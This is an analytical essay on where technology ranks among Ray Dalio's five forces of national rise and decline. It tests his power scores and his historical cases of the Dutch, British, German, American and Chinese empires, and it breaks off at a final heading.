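# Technology as one of Ray Dalio's five big forces

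## The five forces and the place of technology among them

Ray Dalio is an American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that bets on the direction of whole economies, currencies and interest rates. In *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021), he tries to explain why leading countries rise and decline. An animated video of the same title condenses the argument. It was out by early June 2022, when Marketplace's *How to rank the world's economic superpowers, according to Ray Dalio* (2022) described a country ranking based on the book and the video.

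Dalio became interested in history through trading. In August 1971 he was a 22-year-old clerk on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. He expected stocks to plunge, but they jumped. He later found that much the same thing had happened in 1933, and concluded that the events most likely to surprise investors are those that last happened before they were born. The book applies that lesson to 500 years of history, with most attention to the Dutch Republic, Britain, the United States and China. *The Changing World Order* (Dalio, 2020), a September 2020 draft of the study, asks readers to treat his conclusions as "theories rather than facts".

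The central idea is the Big Cycle, Dalio's name for the repeating rise, peak and decline of a leading power, along with its currency and the order it set up. In the draft he put the cycle's usual length at 250 years, give or take 150, and a range that wide makes it easy to fit cases to the pattern.

Five forces drive the cycle. The first is debt and money. A country borrows more and more over several decades until it can no longer repay in money that has kept its value, and then it defaults or prints money. Internal order is the system for governing people within a country. It swings between cooperation and conflict, moving toward conflict as gaps in wealth and values widen. External order is the system by which countries deal with one another. No court can enforce it, so rivals settle serious disputes by tests of strength, often wars. Acts of nature are droughts, floods and pandemics. Human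 inventiveness, above all technology, is the learning and invention that let people solve problems and produce more per hour of work.

Dalio calls the cycles of debt, internal order and external order the three big cycles, and treats them as the core. All three swing back and forth, while technology mostly accumulates. Dalio has never quite settled where to put it.

### From three forces to five

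In the 2020 draft, Dalio named three main forces: the long-term money and debt cycle, the domestic struggle over wealth and power, and the international struggle over them. Technology was not one of the three. His table of 17 drivers of rise and decline has no line for it either, and the nearest entries are education, productivity growth and openness to global thinking. He did count technology among eight measures of a country's strength, and noted that technology and acts of nature had played significant roles in the historical cases.

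Dalio explained the low rank by writing that productivity is the most important force in raising the world's total wealth, but that it improves gradually, and gradual improvements are "not what cause big shifts in who has what wealth and power". He attributed those shifts above all to money and credit. This explanation is his plainest statement that technology does not decide who leads.

The reasoning is flawed, though, because slow global growth is compatible with unequal growth between countries. Dalio himself wrote that productivity has risen at different rates for different people. If output per person grows by 2 percent a year in one country and 1 percent in its rival, the first country's output per person doubles relative to the second's in about 70 years, without any sudden change.

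Dalio's position had shifted slightly by the time he released a chapter, *The Determinants of How the Perpetual Motion Machine Works*, ahead of publication. He again told readers to watch the three cycles, but said that if he were to add "two more determinants to keep in mind", they would be the pace of innovation and acts of nature. (He uses "determinant" for any factor that helps to cause a country's rise or decline.) He called the three cycles and these two additions the "Big Five". He included innovation because he thought it could solve most problems, and elsewhere in the chapter he described inventiveness as humanity's greatest power. In a passage that is hard to reconcile with the draft, he also wrote that countries which cut themselves off from the world, as China did under the late Ming dynasty, fell behind in technology with terrible consequences, and he ranked this among the most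 common reasons empires and dynasties fail.

On 5 November 2021, Dalio told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Ray Dalio on Investing, Management, and the Changing World Order* (2021) that three big things were happening, and "maybe we could stretch that to five". He listed technology fourth, and said he had not fully appreciated either the fourth or the fifth until he studied the last 500 years.

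According to a summary by Shortform, a service that condenses books, the book's last chapter, "The Future", reverses the order and discusses human inventiveness before the three cycles. Dalio is optimistic about further progress, partly because of advances in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. The chapter's charts follow the same order, starting with long-run growth and a ranking of countries by innovation, then covering debt, conflict within and between countries, and natural disasters. The book also describes one scenario in which technology would decide the outcome. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2021), Dalio writes that the threat of mutual destruction should keep the United States and China from war unless a breakthrough, for instance in quantum computing, "gives one of these powers an asymmetrical advantage".

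The video then goes back to three forces, with Dalio opening on "three big things that hadn't happened in my lifetime". Inventiveness appears only as one of eight measures of power. Near the end, he says that the stories of empires stay essentially the same and that only "the clothes the characters wear and the technologies they use" change. He closes by advising countries to earn more than they spend and treat each other well, and inventiveness is one way to do that.

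Dalio groups all five forces explicitly only in his later writing. *Part 2 of a Two-Part Look* (2023) lists them as the five most important drivers of change, with human invention and technology development last.

Technology rose in Dalio's scheme, but unevenly, and its low starting rank may partly reflect how the study began. Dalio was looking for conditions he had not lived through, such as near-zero interest rates, deep political division and a rival on China's scale. Rapid technical change had been going on all his life, so it was unlikely to qualify.

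### Lead, pace and trend

Dalio uses "technology" to mean three different things, and naming them separately clears up much of the confusion about its rank. The first is a country's lead, which is how its science and industry compare with its rivals'. The second is the pace of innovation, which is how fast the world as a whole is inventing, and this is the force in the list of five. The third is the trend, which is the long rise in living standards that past inventions have produced.

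Pace contributes to the trend as speed contributes to distance, so even a slow decade adds something to the total. Dalio often treats the two as one. In the 2023 essay, he describes four forces that create big swings around a fifth, a "productivity-driven uptrend", which makes the force nearly the same thing as the trend it produces.

The lead behaves differently because it is relative. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a country makes 40 of the world's 100 major inventions in one generation and 60 of 300 in the next. It makes 50 percent more inventions than before and its people live better, but its share has dropped from 40 percent to 20 because other countries sped up more. A leading power can lose its lead this way without doing anything worse than it used to.

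Over centuries, the trend is also much larger than the cycles. Dalio illustrates this with a chart of world output per person since 1500, which climbs slowly until about 1800 and steeply afterwards. Output per person had fallen by about 12 percent by the end of the Second World War, but the fall appears as only a small dip on the chart. The early part of the line warrants some caution because the figures before 1870 come mainly from European countries. In 2023 Dalio estimated that the cycles dominate over one to ten years, while the trend has a much bigger effect over ten to thirty years and beyond. An investor with a ten-year horizon therefore has good reason to watch debt first, but debt does not necessarily outrank technology in a century-long contest between powers.

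The gains from technology are not shared evenly. In the draft, Dalio described how the Industrial Revolution moved wealth and power from landowners to the people who owned machines. He expected data and information processing to become the most valuable assets next, with a fight over who obtains the data. In his review of the years 2008 to 2020, he named new technologies, alongside Chinese competition, among the causes of job losses that hollowed out the middle class and fed populism. Technology here affects another of the five forces, the internal order, by changing who is rich within a country and causing conflict as a result.

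### From education to the reserve currency, and back down

Dalio derived his "archetype", or typical cycle, by averaging his measures across the empires he studied. He gave most of the weight to the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, so the archetype is based mainly on those three cases.

A country's rise typically starts after a war has settled who is in charge. Capable leaders build a system of education, by which Dalio means character and work ethic as well as knowledge. Educated people who are open to foreign ideas begin to invent, as the Dutch did with ocean-going ships and the British with industrial machinery. Better methods make the country's goods more competitive abroad. Income from exports raises output, and the country's share of world trade grows too. Long trade routes need military protection, and some of the new techniques help the navy as well as the merchants. Lending,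 bond and stock markets grow to finance all of this, until the country's main city becomes a world financial centre. Foreigners who are paid in the country's currency start to save in it too, which makes it a reserve currency, meaning one that is widely used and saved abroad.

Reserve-currency status lags a country's other strengths, both as they grow and as they decline. Dalio compares it to a common language, which people keep using out of habit after the strengths that spread it have faded.

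The place of invention in this chain is less fixed than the charts suggest. In the draft's summary of the ascent, new technologies come after competitiveness and income growth, because income pays for research. A diagram in the book lists inventiveness straight after strong leadership and ahead of education. Both orders are plausible, since research also raises income. This loop has no obvious starting point, and innovation's early rise in the average cycle is weak evidence that it sets off the rest of the chain.

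The decline begins while the country still looks strong. Its workers have become expensive. Rivals copy its methods, and Dalio notes that copying takes less time and money than inventing, so they can catch up. In June 2025, he put the delay at about six months for good ideas in open use (Fortune, 2025). Because the country issues a reserve currency, foreigners are eager to lend to it, which hides the decline for a while. The government borrows to pay for consumption at home and armies abroad, and the gap between rich and poor widens. Eventually a downturn makes the debts unpayable. The central bank prints money, factions at home turn on each other, and a rival of comparable strength challenges the country. The cycle ends when foreign holders sell the currency.

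In this account, technology has most of its effect early on. It helps a country rise, and the country's advantage starts to erode as the technology spreads to rivals. Debt and war finally bring down a leading power.

### How Dalio scores a country's power

Dalio's eight measures of power are education, innovation and technology, competitiveness, military strength, trade, economic output, financial centre and reserve currency status. His full model has 18 main determinants, which are these eight measures, the three big cycles and seven others. The seven others are geology, acts of nature, infrastructure and investment, how efficiently a country allocates its resources, the character and determination of its people, the rule of law, and gaps in wealth, opportunity and values.

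Each determinant has a gauge that combines several statistics. Dalio (2022), in *Country Power Index 2022*, explains that the gauge for innovation and technology gives about half its weight to a country's share of the world's patents, researchers, research spending and venture capital, and the rest to outside rankings and innovation per person. Size therefore counts for a great deal. Dalio intended this, and chose his weights by imagining who would win a competition like the Olympics or a war. Singapore, which he regards as extremely capable but small, scores below average.

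The gauges report z-scores. A z-score shows how far a reading lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of readings around that average:

z = (country's reading − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the average country accounts for 4 percent of the world's research spending and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. A country with 14 percent then scores (14 − 4) ÷ 5, or +2. If every country doubled its research budget, the shares and scores would not change. The gauge therefore tracks a country's lead but barely reflects the pace of innovation worldwide, which is what Dalio counts among his five forces.

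Dalio combines the gauges into an empire score, a single number from 0 to 1 for a country's overall power. On his historical charts, 1 marks the highest level any empire has reached, and the lines are 30-year moving averages, which smooth out sudden jumps. The book covers 11 present-day powers; the 2022 index and its successor, *The Great Powers Index* (2024), cover 24.

In the 2020 draft, the score was a roughly equal average of the eight measures, and Dalio describes it the same way in the video. In the book, in a passage that *Understanding the Big Cycle* reproduces, it is "a roughly equal average of 18 measures of strength". If a country scores +1.0 on every measure and then improves to +1.8 in innovation alone, its overall score rises to 1.10 with eight measures and to about 1.04 with 18. With equal weights, technology's direct contribution falls from an eighth to an eighteenth, although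 better technology would probably raise trade, output and military strength in time.

The choice of measures also affects what the charts can prove. The eight-measure score leaves out debt and internal conflict, so it can at least be compared with them. The 18-measure score includes both, so a country that piles up debt automatically loses points. Technology is included in both versions, so high empire scores and high innovation scores go together partly because one is used to calculate the other. Dalio concedes that his indicators "both reflect and drive" the swings. Finding out whether technology moves a country up or down requires checking which measure changed first in each case and what else was happening at the time.

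## The Dutch and British empires: inventing, copying and losing the lead

The Dutch Republic grew out of a revolt against Spain, from which its provinces declared independence in 1581. They had only one to two million people, but their merchants soon ran the world's largest trading network. Dalio places the empire's peak around 1650 and its collapse in the 1780s.

Dalio attributes the Dutch rise to education and inventiveness. The two inventions he considers most important are ships that could sail around the world and capitalism, by which he means public markets for debt and shares. The Dutch East India Company, which had a trading monopoly from the state and its own armed forces, sold shares to the public in 1602, and investors traded them in Amsterdam on what he considers the first stock exchange. A voyage to Asia was expensive and could end in shipwreck, but selling shares spread the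 cost and risk among many savers.

Both claims go too far. Portuguese and Spanish ships had been crossing oceans for a century, and in one of the book's charts Dalio himself marks ships as the innovation behind Spain's rise. The Dutch made shipping cheap. From the 1590s their yards built the fluyt, a plain cargo ship with a large hold and a small crew. It suited the bulk trades of northern Europe better than the voyage to Asia. The historian Kristof Glamann, quoted by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein in *Continuity and Change*, says that in the second half of the 17th century the Dutch owned more shipping than Spain, Portugal, France, England, Scotland and Germany combined.

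Dutch finance had forerunners too. In *Citations, Bibliography, and Index for Principles for Dealing with the Changing World*, the published notes to the book, Dalio cites an article on Venetian government bonds. He also cites a page on the Song dynasty, around the year 1000, for a passage in the China chapter about "the first stock companies". But a huge company whose shares anyone could buy and resell was new.

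Technology explains a large part of the Dutch rise if the stock exchange counts as a technological invention, but much less if the exchange belongs under money and debt, the force where Dalio usually puts capital markets.

### A quarter of the world's inventions

In the video, Dalio says the Dutch came up with a quarter of all major inventions in the world. The 2020 draft dates this figure first to the Dutch peak in the 17th century and later to the early 17th century, where a footnote calls it a rough estimate from internal calculations. The video omits the date and the caveat, and Dalio (2026) repeated the figure without either in an Instagram caption in April.

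One chart in the book shows the Dutch share of major inventions over 30-year periods. Another shows major inventions per million people in the Netherlands, Britain and France, with a Dutch peak that Dalio labels "unprecedented". According to Dalio's notes, the invention data in both charts come from a single reference book, *The Timetables of Technology* (1994) by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. His invention charts for Spain, Britain, Germany and the United States use the same source. Dalio does not explain in the notes how his researchers decided which entries were major or how they assigned each one to a country.

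The numbers are small. The per-person chart stops at nine inventions per million people, so with a population of two million, it can show at most 18 Dutch inventions. Assuming both charts cover the same 30-year periods, 18 inventions would be a quarter of a world total of 72. Removing five doubtful Dutch entries would lower the share to 13 out of 67, or 19 percent.

Any such list has many doubtful entries. Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutchman, built an early submarine in London around 1620 while working for the English king, and a compiler could credit it to either country. Ships are even harder, because a compiler could count a group of related innovations as one invention or many. Unger notes in *Ships, shipping, technological change* that when Francis Bacon praised the compass in 1620, he was using it to stand for a whole complex of innovations in navigation, ship design and shipping.

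Western compilers probably overstate Europe's share of the world's inventions because they know European workshops better than Chinese or Indian ones. They also choose inventions that later proved important. A clever device is more likely to be remembered if its country went on to industrialise, which makes inventiveness look like a better predictor of success than it was.

The Dutch did lead in technology. *Dutch Treat* (Klein, 2009) quotes a review of a history by Karel Davids, who describes the northern Netherlands as the technological leader during much of the 17th and 18th centuries. This is good evidence of a Dutch lead, but it doesn't support the 25 percent figure.

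### Dutch growth and the copying of ships

Dalio usually has education leading to invention, then trade, then wealth, but economic historians give reasons to doubt that order in the Dutch case. For Dutch incomes he relies on Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen, who trace the growth of Holland's economy back to 1347, more than two centuries before independence. Another of his main sources, *The First Modern Economy* by Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, emphasises flexible markets for land, labour and goods, and farmers who specialised and bought their grain from abroad. On this view, a commercial society came first and gave people reasons to improve ships, and the better ships then made it richer.

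In the video's simple account of the Dutch decline, British shipbuilders, who had cheaper workers, hired Dutch designers and built better ships for less. In a made-up example, an old design takes 100 days of labour and the Dutch design takes 70, while Dutch workers cost 10 a day and British workers cost 8. While only the Dutch have the new design, their ship costs 700 in labour and the British ship costs 800. Once the British have it too, their ship costs 560. The Dutch still have their knowledge and skill, but their higher wages now make their ships more expensive.

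The mechanism is plausible, and it explains why a rich country needs to keep inventing. But Dalio gives no dates, shipyards or prices, so it is hard to say how much of the Dutch decline it caused. England also restricted Dutch trade by law. Its Navigation Act of 1651 reserved trade with its American colonies for English ships, and the two countries fought a war over trade the following year. Part of what looks like lost Dutch competitiveness was therefore the result of England excluding Dutch ships.

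The timing is also awkward. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, whom *Continuity and Change* cites, dates Dutch economic dominance from about 1625 to 1675. According to Davids, the Dutch still led in technology well into the eighteenth century. They measure different things, but if both scholars are roughly right, the Dutch lost their economic dominance while they still led in technology.

The final collapse was military and financial. Dutch merchants had traded arms with the American rebels, and Britain went to war with the Republic in 1780. Dalio, citing de Vries and van der Woude, says the Dutch lost mainly because they had let their navy run down while they spent at home. The East India Company lost half its ships and its main routes. It then borrowed heavily from the Bank of Amsterdam, which created new money to save it. Depositors noticed, and accounts backed by coin fell from 17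 million guilders in March 1780 to 300,000 in January 1783. The pound took over as the leading reserve currency. A French army ended the Republic in 1795.

In this last stage, the Dutch still knew how to build warships but had chosen not to pay for enough of them. Wealthy Dutch savers had meanwhile been moving their money into British investments, which helped finance their country's rival. Britain also had about four times as many people. A small country can hold off a larger one while it has better methods, but once both use the same methods, size begins to matter. The Dutch case is decent evidence that technology helps a small power rise and that copying wears the advantage away, but it is weak evidence that losing the technological lead brought the empire down.

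### Britain overtook first and industrialised later

Dalio credits Britain's dominance to inventiveness, capitalism, ships and military strength, and treats the steam engine as central. At its peak in the 19th century, Britain had 2.5 percent of the world's people, produced 20 percent of the world's income and controlled over 40 percent of the world's exports. The scale on his chart of invention shares for Britain, France and the Netherlands reaches 70 percent, presumably because of Britain. Even allowing for the biases of the list, that lead is far bigger than the one he claims for the Dutch.

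But by Dalio's own dates, factories and steam cannot explain why Britain became stronger than the Dutch, because he has Britain passing them around 1750 and the Industrial Revolution starting around 1760. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output per person grew slowly, at well under 1 percent a year, until about 1830, so the large gains from industrialization came even later. Those gains explain how Britain later got so far ahead of everyone. Dalio's chart in the book does mark an earlier British innovation, but it is a financial one, learning to borrow and invest as the Dutch did.

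Historians disagree about what started industrialisation, and some reverse Dalio's order. Robert Allen argues that success in trade came before the machines and helped bring them about. Trade raised British wages, and Britain also had cheap coal, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there but would have lost money elsewhere. Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines. Allen's argument would also explain why the Dutch, who paid high wages too but had no comparable supply of cheap coal, did not industrialise first.

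Joel Mokyr, whose influence Dalio acknowledges, is closer to the book's view. He stresses the spread of useful knowledge during the Enlightenment and the skill of British craftsmen who could turn ideas into working machines. Most of those craftsmen learned through apprenticeships, though, so Mokyr's argument supports Dalio only if "education" covers far more than schools. Dalio also cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who start with politics. They argue that after the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances, so lenders trusted the government to repay and borrowing became cheaper. Allen's theory better explains why particular machines appeared in Britain, while North and Weingast better explain why Britain was winning wars before it had them. Neither theory gives much support to the idea that invention was the first cause.

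### Why France did not lead

France had many of the same strengths as Britain. According to Aure's Notes' *Summary of The Changing World Order by Ray Dalio*, a reader's summary of the book, the indicators pointed to France becoming as great a power as Britain. Dalio's chart of inventions per million people shows France behind Britain, but France had roughly three times Britain's population at the time, so even a low rate per person meant a substantial number of inventions.

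Dalio's explanation is mostly about money and politics. A French trading company's shares rose in a bubble and crashed. A law then banned interest above 5 percent, which left companies short of capital because lenders could not charge enough to cover the risk of a new business. Wars drained the treasury, and Aure's Notes reports that the French tax system raised about half as much as Britain's centralised one. The monarchy handled its debts and its critics badly. Revolution followed in 1789, and by 1796 the French currency had collapsed.

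France had capable inventors. Claude Berthollet worked out how to bleach cloth with chlorine in the 1780s, and Nicolas-Louis Robert patented a machine for making continuous paper in 1799. British firms did much to turn both inventions into large businesses. The comparison suggests that Britain's advantage lay largely in putting inventions to use, which depended on finance and stable government. This is some of the best evidence in the book that a country needs the other forces to turn technology into power.

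### Germany catches up

Britain's lead shrank after 1870, during the Second Industrial Revolution of steel, electricity and chemicals. Dalio writes that Britain's share of world inventions fell steadily while the American and German shares rose. He adds that Germany overtook Britain in patent applications, won more Nobel prizes than Britain between 1900 and 1913, and spent a larger share of its output on public education. By his figures, German manufacturing grew from less than half of Britain's in 1860 to about 75 percent of it in 1900.

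These measures vary in quality. Patent numbers depend on patent law as well as inventiveness, and British applications jumped after Parliament cut the fees in 1883. The Nobel prizes began only in 1901 and often rewarded much older work, so they confirm Germany's strength in science but don't show when it developed. The manufacturing figures are the most relevant to power, and they show Britain still ahead in 1900, even though Germany had been gaining on it for forty years.

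Germany both copied British technology and invented its own. *How Germany Copied Britain and Built an Industrial Power* (From Poverty to Progress) describes German engineers touring British factories and buying British machines piece by piece. *The Ossified Economy* (Nagler, 2022) attributes Germany's rise in the late 19th century to radical innovation and entrepreneurship. The two accounts are consistent if Germany used British methods to catch up in older industries such as rail, then moved ahead in newer ones such as synthetic dyes.

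Britain's failure to keep up has several explanations. The historian David Landes, whom Dalio cites on Germany, gave great weight to German schools and technical training. Bernard Elbaum and William Lazonick, whom Dalio also cites in his notes, blamed British institutions that had suited small competing firms and then resisted the change to large modern corporations. Population size mattered again. By 1913 Germany had about 67 million people and the United States almost 100 million, against Britain's 46 million. Once both countries could use the same machines as Britain, Britain's share of world output was going to fall even if it made no mistakes.

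### Technology, war or debt

Dalio judges that the United States was comparable to Britain economically and militarily by about 1900, 14 years before the First World War, so the war cannot have caused Britain's relative economic decline. Debt is an equally poor explanation. Britain's national debt had been shrinking relative to its economy for most of the century since Waterloo, and Britain was the world's largest foreign investor. Dalio nevertheless writes in the 2020 draft that late Victorian Britain became indulgent and started to borrow excessively. He seems to have fitted Britain to his typical cycle, in which a declining power borrows too much.

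The world wars then did enormous damage. Britain paid for about a third of its effort in the second by borrowing from its allies and colonies. Although it won, it could not repay them without severe tax rises or spending cuts. The government restricted the sale of its bonds and, in 1949, devalued the pound by 30 percent against the dollar. Around half of world trade was still in sterling in 1960. The pound lost its role as a major reserve currency only after another devaluation in 1967, almost a century after Britain's share of inventions began to fall.

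So the answer depends on what "primacy" means. Britain lost its economic lead because other countries grew, through technology it no longer monopolised and larger populations. The wars and their debts ended its financial and imperial position much faster than industrial decline would have. Without the wars, Britain would probably still have fallen behind the United States, but it would have kept far more of its wealth.

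Germany's history is hard to explain if technology decides which country leads. By 1913 its schools, patents and laboratories had made it a serious challenger, but diplomacy and war kept it from becoming the next leading power. It fought two world wars against stronger coalitions and lost both. Dalio suggests that new weapons won the second war and calls the nuclear bomb the most important of them, but Germany surrendered three months before the United States used one.

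### A law from a handful of empires

Dalio picked the Dutch, the British and the Americans because they succeeded, which weakens any theory based on them. Even if every leading empire was inventive, inventive countries may not usually become leading empires. Germany was inventive and did not become one, and neither did the small, rich places that Dalio calls "boutique countries", such as Switzerland, which he leaves out because they are not large enough. *Understanding the Big Cycle* asks why he does not start with Spain, whose silver coins circulated around the world. He does chart Spain's rise and fall in the book, but it is not one of his main cases, and it owed much of its wealth to American silver.

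The Dutch and British cases are also not independent. Britain hired Dutch designers, copied Dutch finance, attracted Dutch savings and defeated the Dutch navy. The Dutch decline and the British rise are largely one event, so treating them as two confirmations of a pattern counts some of the evidence twice. Dalio also built his typical cycle mostly by averaging the Dutch, British and American records, so their resemblance to it proves very little.

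The loose timing is a bigger problem because the book has so many cycles. A reviewer for the American Institute for Economic Research complained of losing track of them.

Dalio concedes that other people have spent their lives studying these fields and that he knows only a tiny part of what he would like to know. In his defence, he also looked at other major powers and at Chinese dynasties going back to about the year 600, and he says he gathered the statistics before he had an argument to make. He suspects that readers who chose their own statistics would see a similar picture. They might well, since few historians would deny that the Dutch and then the British rose and declined, but different statistics could still support different explanations. He also describes his approach as practical rather than academic, and an investor who spreads his bets can profit from a pattern that holds only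 somewhat more often than chance.

Dalio came closer to a proper test with internal conflict. Using about 2,200 years of combined history from nine great powers, he sorted periods by how many economic measures were unusually bad and checked how often civil war, rebellion or revolution followed within five years. The rate was 12 percent when fewer than 40 percent of the measures were bad and 30 percent when more than 80 percent were. This method also counts the cases where no such conflict followed, which made up 70 percent of the worst periods. The book's charts include nothing similar for technology. An equivalent test would be to take every country that led in inventions at some point, including Germany in 1910, and count how many had gained power 50 years later.

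## The United States and China: what the scores show about technology

Dalio's chart of the American rise marks two waves of innovation. During the Second Industrial Revolution, American companies built huge businesses in steel, electrical equipment and machinery. The digital revolution later brought computers, chips and the internet. The American-led world order, which he dates from the end of the Second World War, began between the two waves.

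The first wave fits his theory fairly well, since American industry had overtaken Britain's by 1900. But becoming the global leader took the United States almost another half-century and two world wars, which ruined its main rivals and left American factories intact.

The digital revolution fits less well, because one of the book's timelines places the peak of the American empire before it. In *The Changing World Order Ch. 6* (Dalio, 2020), a draft of the China chapter, Dalio writes that the United States continued to excel in technology and finance while its education, competitiveness and shares of world trade and output declined. So the country lost relative power even though it kept its technological lead for decades. The charts can't show whether it would have declined faster without computers.

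### China's early inventions

China is a harder case for the theory. Dalio says it had the world's most innovative and dynamic economy under the Song dynasty (960–1279). Chinese printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, sailors steered by compass, and the army had gunpowder weapons. Yet the Song lost northern China, including their capital, to invaders from Manchuria in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest in 1279. The Mongols employed Chinese engineers in their sieges, so some of the Song's technology helped their enemies.

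China was also powerful at times when it was not especially inventive. According to Dalio, it reached its greatest size under the early Qing dynasty, in the 1600s and 1700s, when it governed more than a third of the world's people. European science was already moving ahead by then. China ranks among the strongest powers for most of Dalio's 1,400-year chart. Its large population would probably have ranked it high even without its inventions, though Dalio could argue that they helped.

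Leading the world also required a government that wanted contact with other countries. In the early 1400s, Ming fleets sailed as far as East Africa. The court ended the voyages in the 1430s, although its shipbuilders still knew how to build the ships. China's early inventions did not bring it lasting world leadership, which suggests that inventiveness is not enough and that a country's rulers decide much of what it does with its inventions.

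The nineteenth century supports Dalio better. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, a British force with steam-powered gunboats defeated China, which had about 15 times Britain's population. Dalio places China's steep decline between about 1840 and 1950. Foreign weapons were only part of the cause, since the Taiping Rebellion and other civil wars also wrecked the country.

### Catching up with other people's technology

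A table in the book compares China in 1949, 1978 and 2018. From 1949 to 1978, literacy rose from 47 to 66 percent and life expectancy from 41 to 66 years, but output per person grew by only about 2 percent a year. Over the next 40 years, output per person grew by more than 8 percent a year, reaching 25 times its 1978 level.

The big change in 1978 was that Deng Xiaoping and his allies began to allow private business and foreign investment. Chinese firms bought or copied existing foreign machinery. Better education and health made this easier, but they hadn't produced rapid growth on their own. China's rise, the fastest in the book, began with this foreign technology, and most of the country's own advanced inventions came later.

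China caught up in education too. By Dalio's count, the number of Americans with science and engineering degrees rose from 3 million to 8 million between 1980 and about 2020, while China's number rose from 1 million to 21 million. The American share of the world total fell from 29 to 11 percent.

### First in technology and still declining

In 2021, Dalio gave the United States 2.0 and China 1.5 for innovation and technology, the two highest scores among his 11 powers. The table below compares those scores with the ones in his 2024 index. All rows except the last show z-scores or averages of z-scores. Higher is better, so a low debt score means a heavy debt burden.

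| Measure | US 2021 | China 2021 | US 2024 | China 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and technology | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Education | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Competitiveness | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Military strength | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Trade | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Economic output | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Financial centre | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Reserve currency status | 1.7 | −0.7 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
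| *Simple average of these eight* | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Debt burden | −1.8 | 0.3 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Internal conflict | −2.0 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Overall power (0 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The simple averages, which are an illustration and not Dalio's formula, show how little technology counts when all eight measures have equal weight. In 2021 the American average was 0.5 higher than the Chinese one, and the gap is still 0.5 without technology. To close the gap through technology alone, China would have to raise its technology score from 1.5 to 5.5, but no country in the 2021 tables scores above 2.7 on any measure.

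Finance affects the average far more. Without the financial centre and reserve currency measures, China leads by 1.48 to 1.38, so the whole American lead in this average comes from the dollar and American capital markets. Dalio thinks reserve currencies outlast the strengths that created them, so part of that lead may reflect past American strengths.

When all the measures have equal weight, technology can be decisive only by changing the others. A one-point gain in technology alone would raise the average by 0.125. If that gain also raised trade, output and military strength by half a point each, the average would rise by about 0.31.

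Dalio's reports for 2022 and 2024 describe the United States as the strongest power but "in gradual decline". The country ranks first in technology, and its decline comes from other measures. In the 2024 index, the American technology score is flat over both three and 20 years, while the 20-year trends in debt, internal order, education and infrastructure are all getting worse.

The index also forecasts economic growth over the next ten years. Its estimate of growth per worker gives innovation a weight of only 3 percent, compared with 35 percent for indebtedness. South Korea scores 6.0 for innovation relative to its income, the highest of the 24 countries. If the model simply multiplies scores by weights, that score adds about as much to the estimate as a half-point improvement in indebtedness. Dalio expects South Korea to grow by 1.8 percent a year, against 4.0 percent for China and 1.4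 percent for the United States. Some of the benefits of innovation probably enter the model through productivity and investment, but 3 percent is still very little for what he calls "the greatest force of humanity" in the same report.

### China narrows the gap

China has almost caught up on Dalio's technology gauge. The American lead was 0.5 in both the book and the 2022 index, but only 0.1 in 2024. Meanwhile, the gap between the two countries' simple averages rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and stayed there. China gained in technology but slipped in competitiveness, trade and finance.

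The editions aren't fully comparable, because Dalio revises his data and methods and expanded from 11 countries to 24. China's overall score rose from 0.75 in the book to 0.80 in the 2024 index, yet the index describes its power over the previous three years as flat, so the revisions probably explain some of the increase. The technology trend is more believable, because the 2024 index also rates China as improving in technology over three years. That index appears to be the latest, since loveMONEY's *The world's strongest nations, ranked* describes it as "last compiled in 2024".

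### Patents, prizes and research

A technology score depends heavily on which measures it includes. In a comparison that also covers the eurozone, Dalio gives China 41 percent of the world's patents and the United States 17 percent, but he gives China only 2 percent of Nobel prizes and the United States 32 percent.

Both measures have serious problems. Chinese local governments long paid companies and universities to file patents, so many applications cover inventions of little value. Many Nobel prizes reward discoveries made when China was poor and had few modern laboratories. The average of the two shares is 24.5 percent for the United States and 21.5 percent for China, but these figures are close only because China's large lead in patents offsets the United States' large lead in Nobel prizes.

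Patent counts also depend on the method. China has 58 percent of the world's patent applications in the 2022 index, compared with 41 percent of patents in the book a year earlier. China's share can't have grown that much in a year, so Dalio's researchers probably counted something different. The figures for research spending are steadier and suggest a modest American lead. In 2022, the United States accounted for 27 percent of the world total and China for 23 percent.

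Independent rankings disagree just as much. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, which Harvard researchers published in 2025, puts the United States ahead of China in all five of its sectors: semiconductors, artificial intelligence, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. The lead in biotechnology is narrow. Europe's total score is about half that of the United States and two-thirds that of China, which implies that China's score is about three-quarters of the American one.

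The Belfer Center gives semiconductors 35 percent of the weight and quantum technology only 5 percent. The United States leads in every sector, so different weights would change the size of its lead but could not put China first.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tracks high-quality research and reaches almost the opposite result. It found the United States ahead in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and China ahead in 57 of them in 2019–2023, according to MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race*. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025) reported in late 2025 that China was first in 66 of 74.

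These results are compatible because they measure different things. The Belfer Center includes investment, skilled workers, supply chains and production, while the Australian count covers research. China may well publish more of the best research while American companies and their allies control more of the money and equipment. The Belfer approach is closer to what Dalio means by power, but the Australian one may be a better sign of future power. If so, China has taken the lead in research but not yet in overall power. Either research takes a long time to affect power or its effect is weaker than Dalio's cycle implies, and it is too early to tell which.

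### Does the winner of the technology war win everything?

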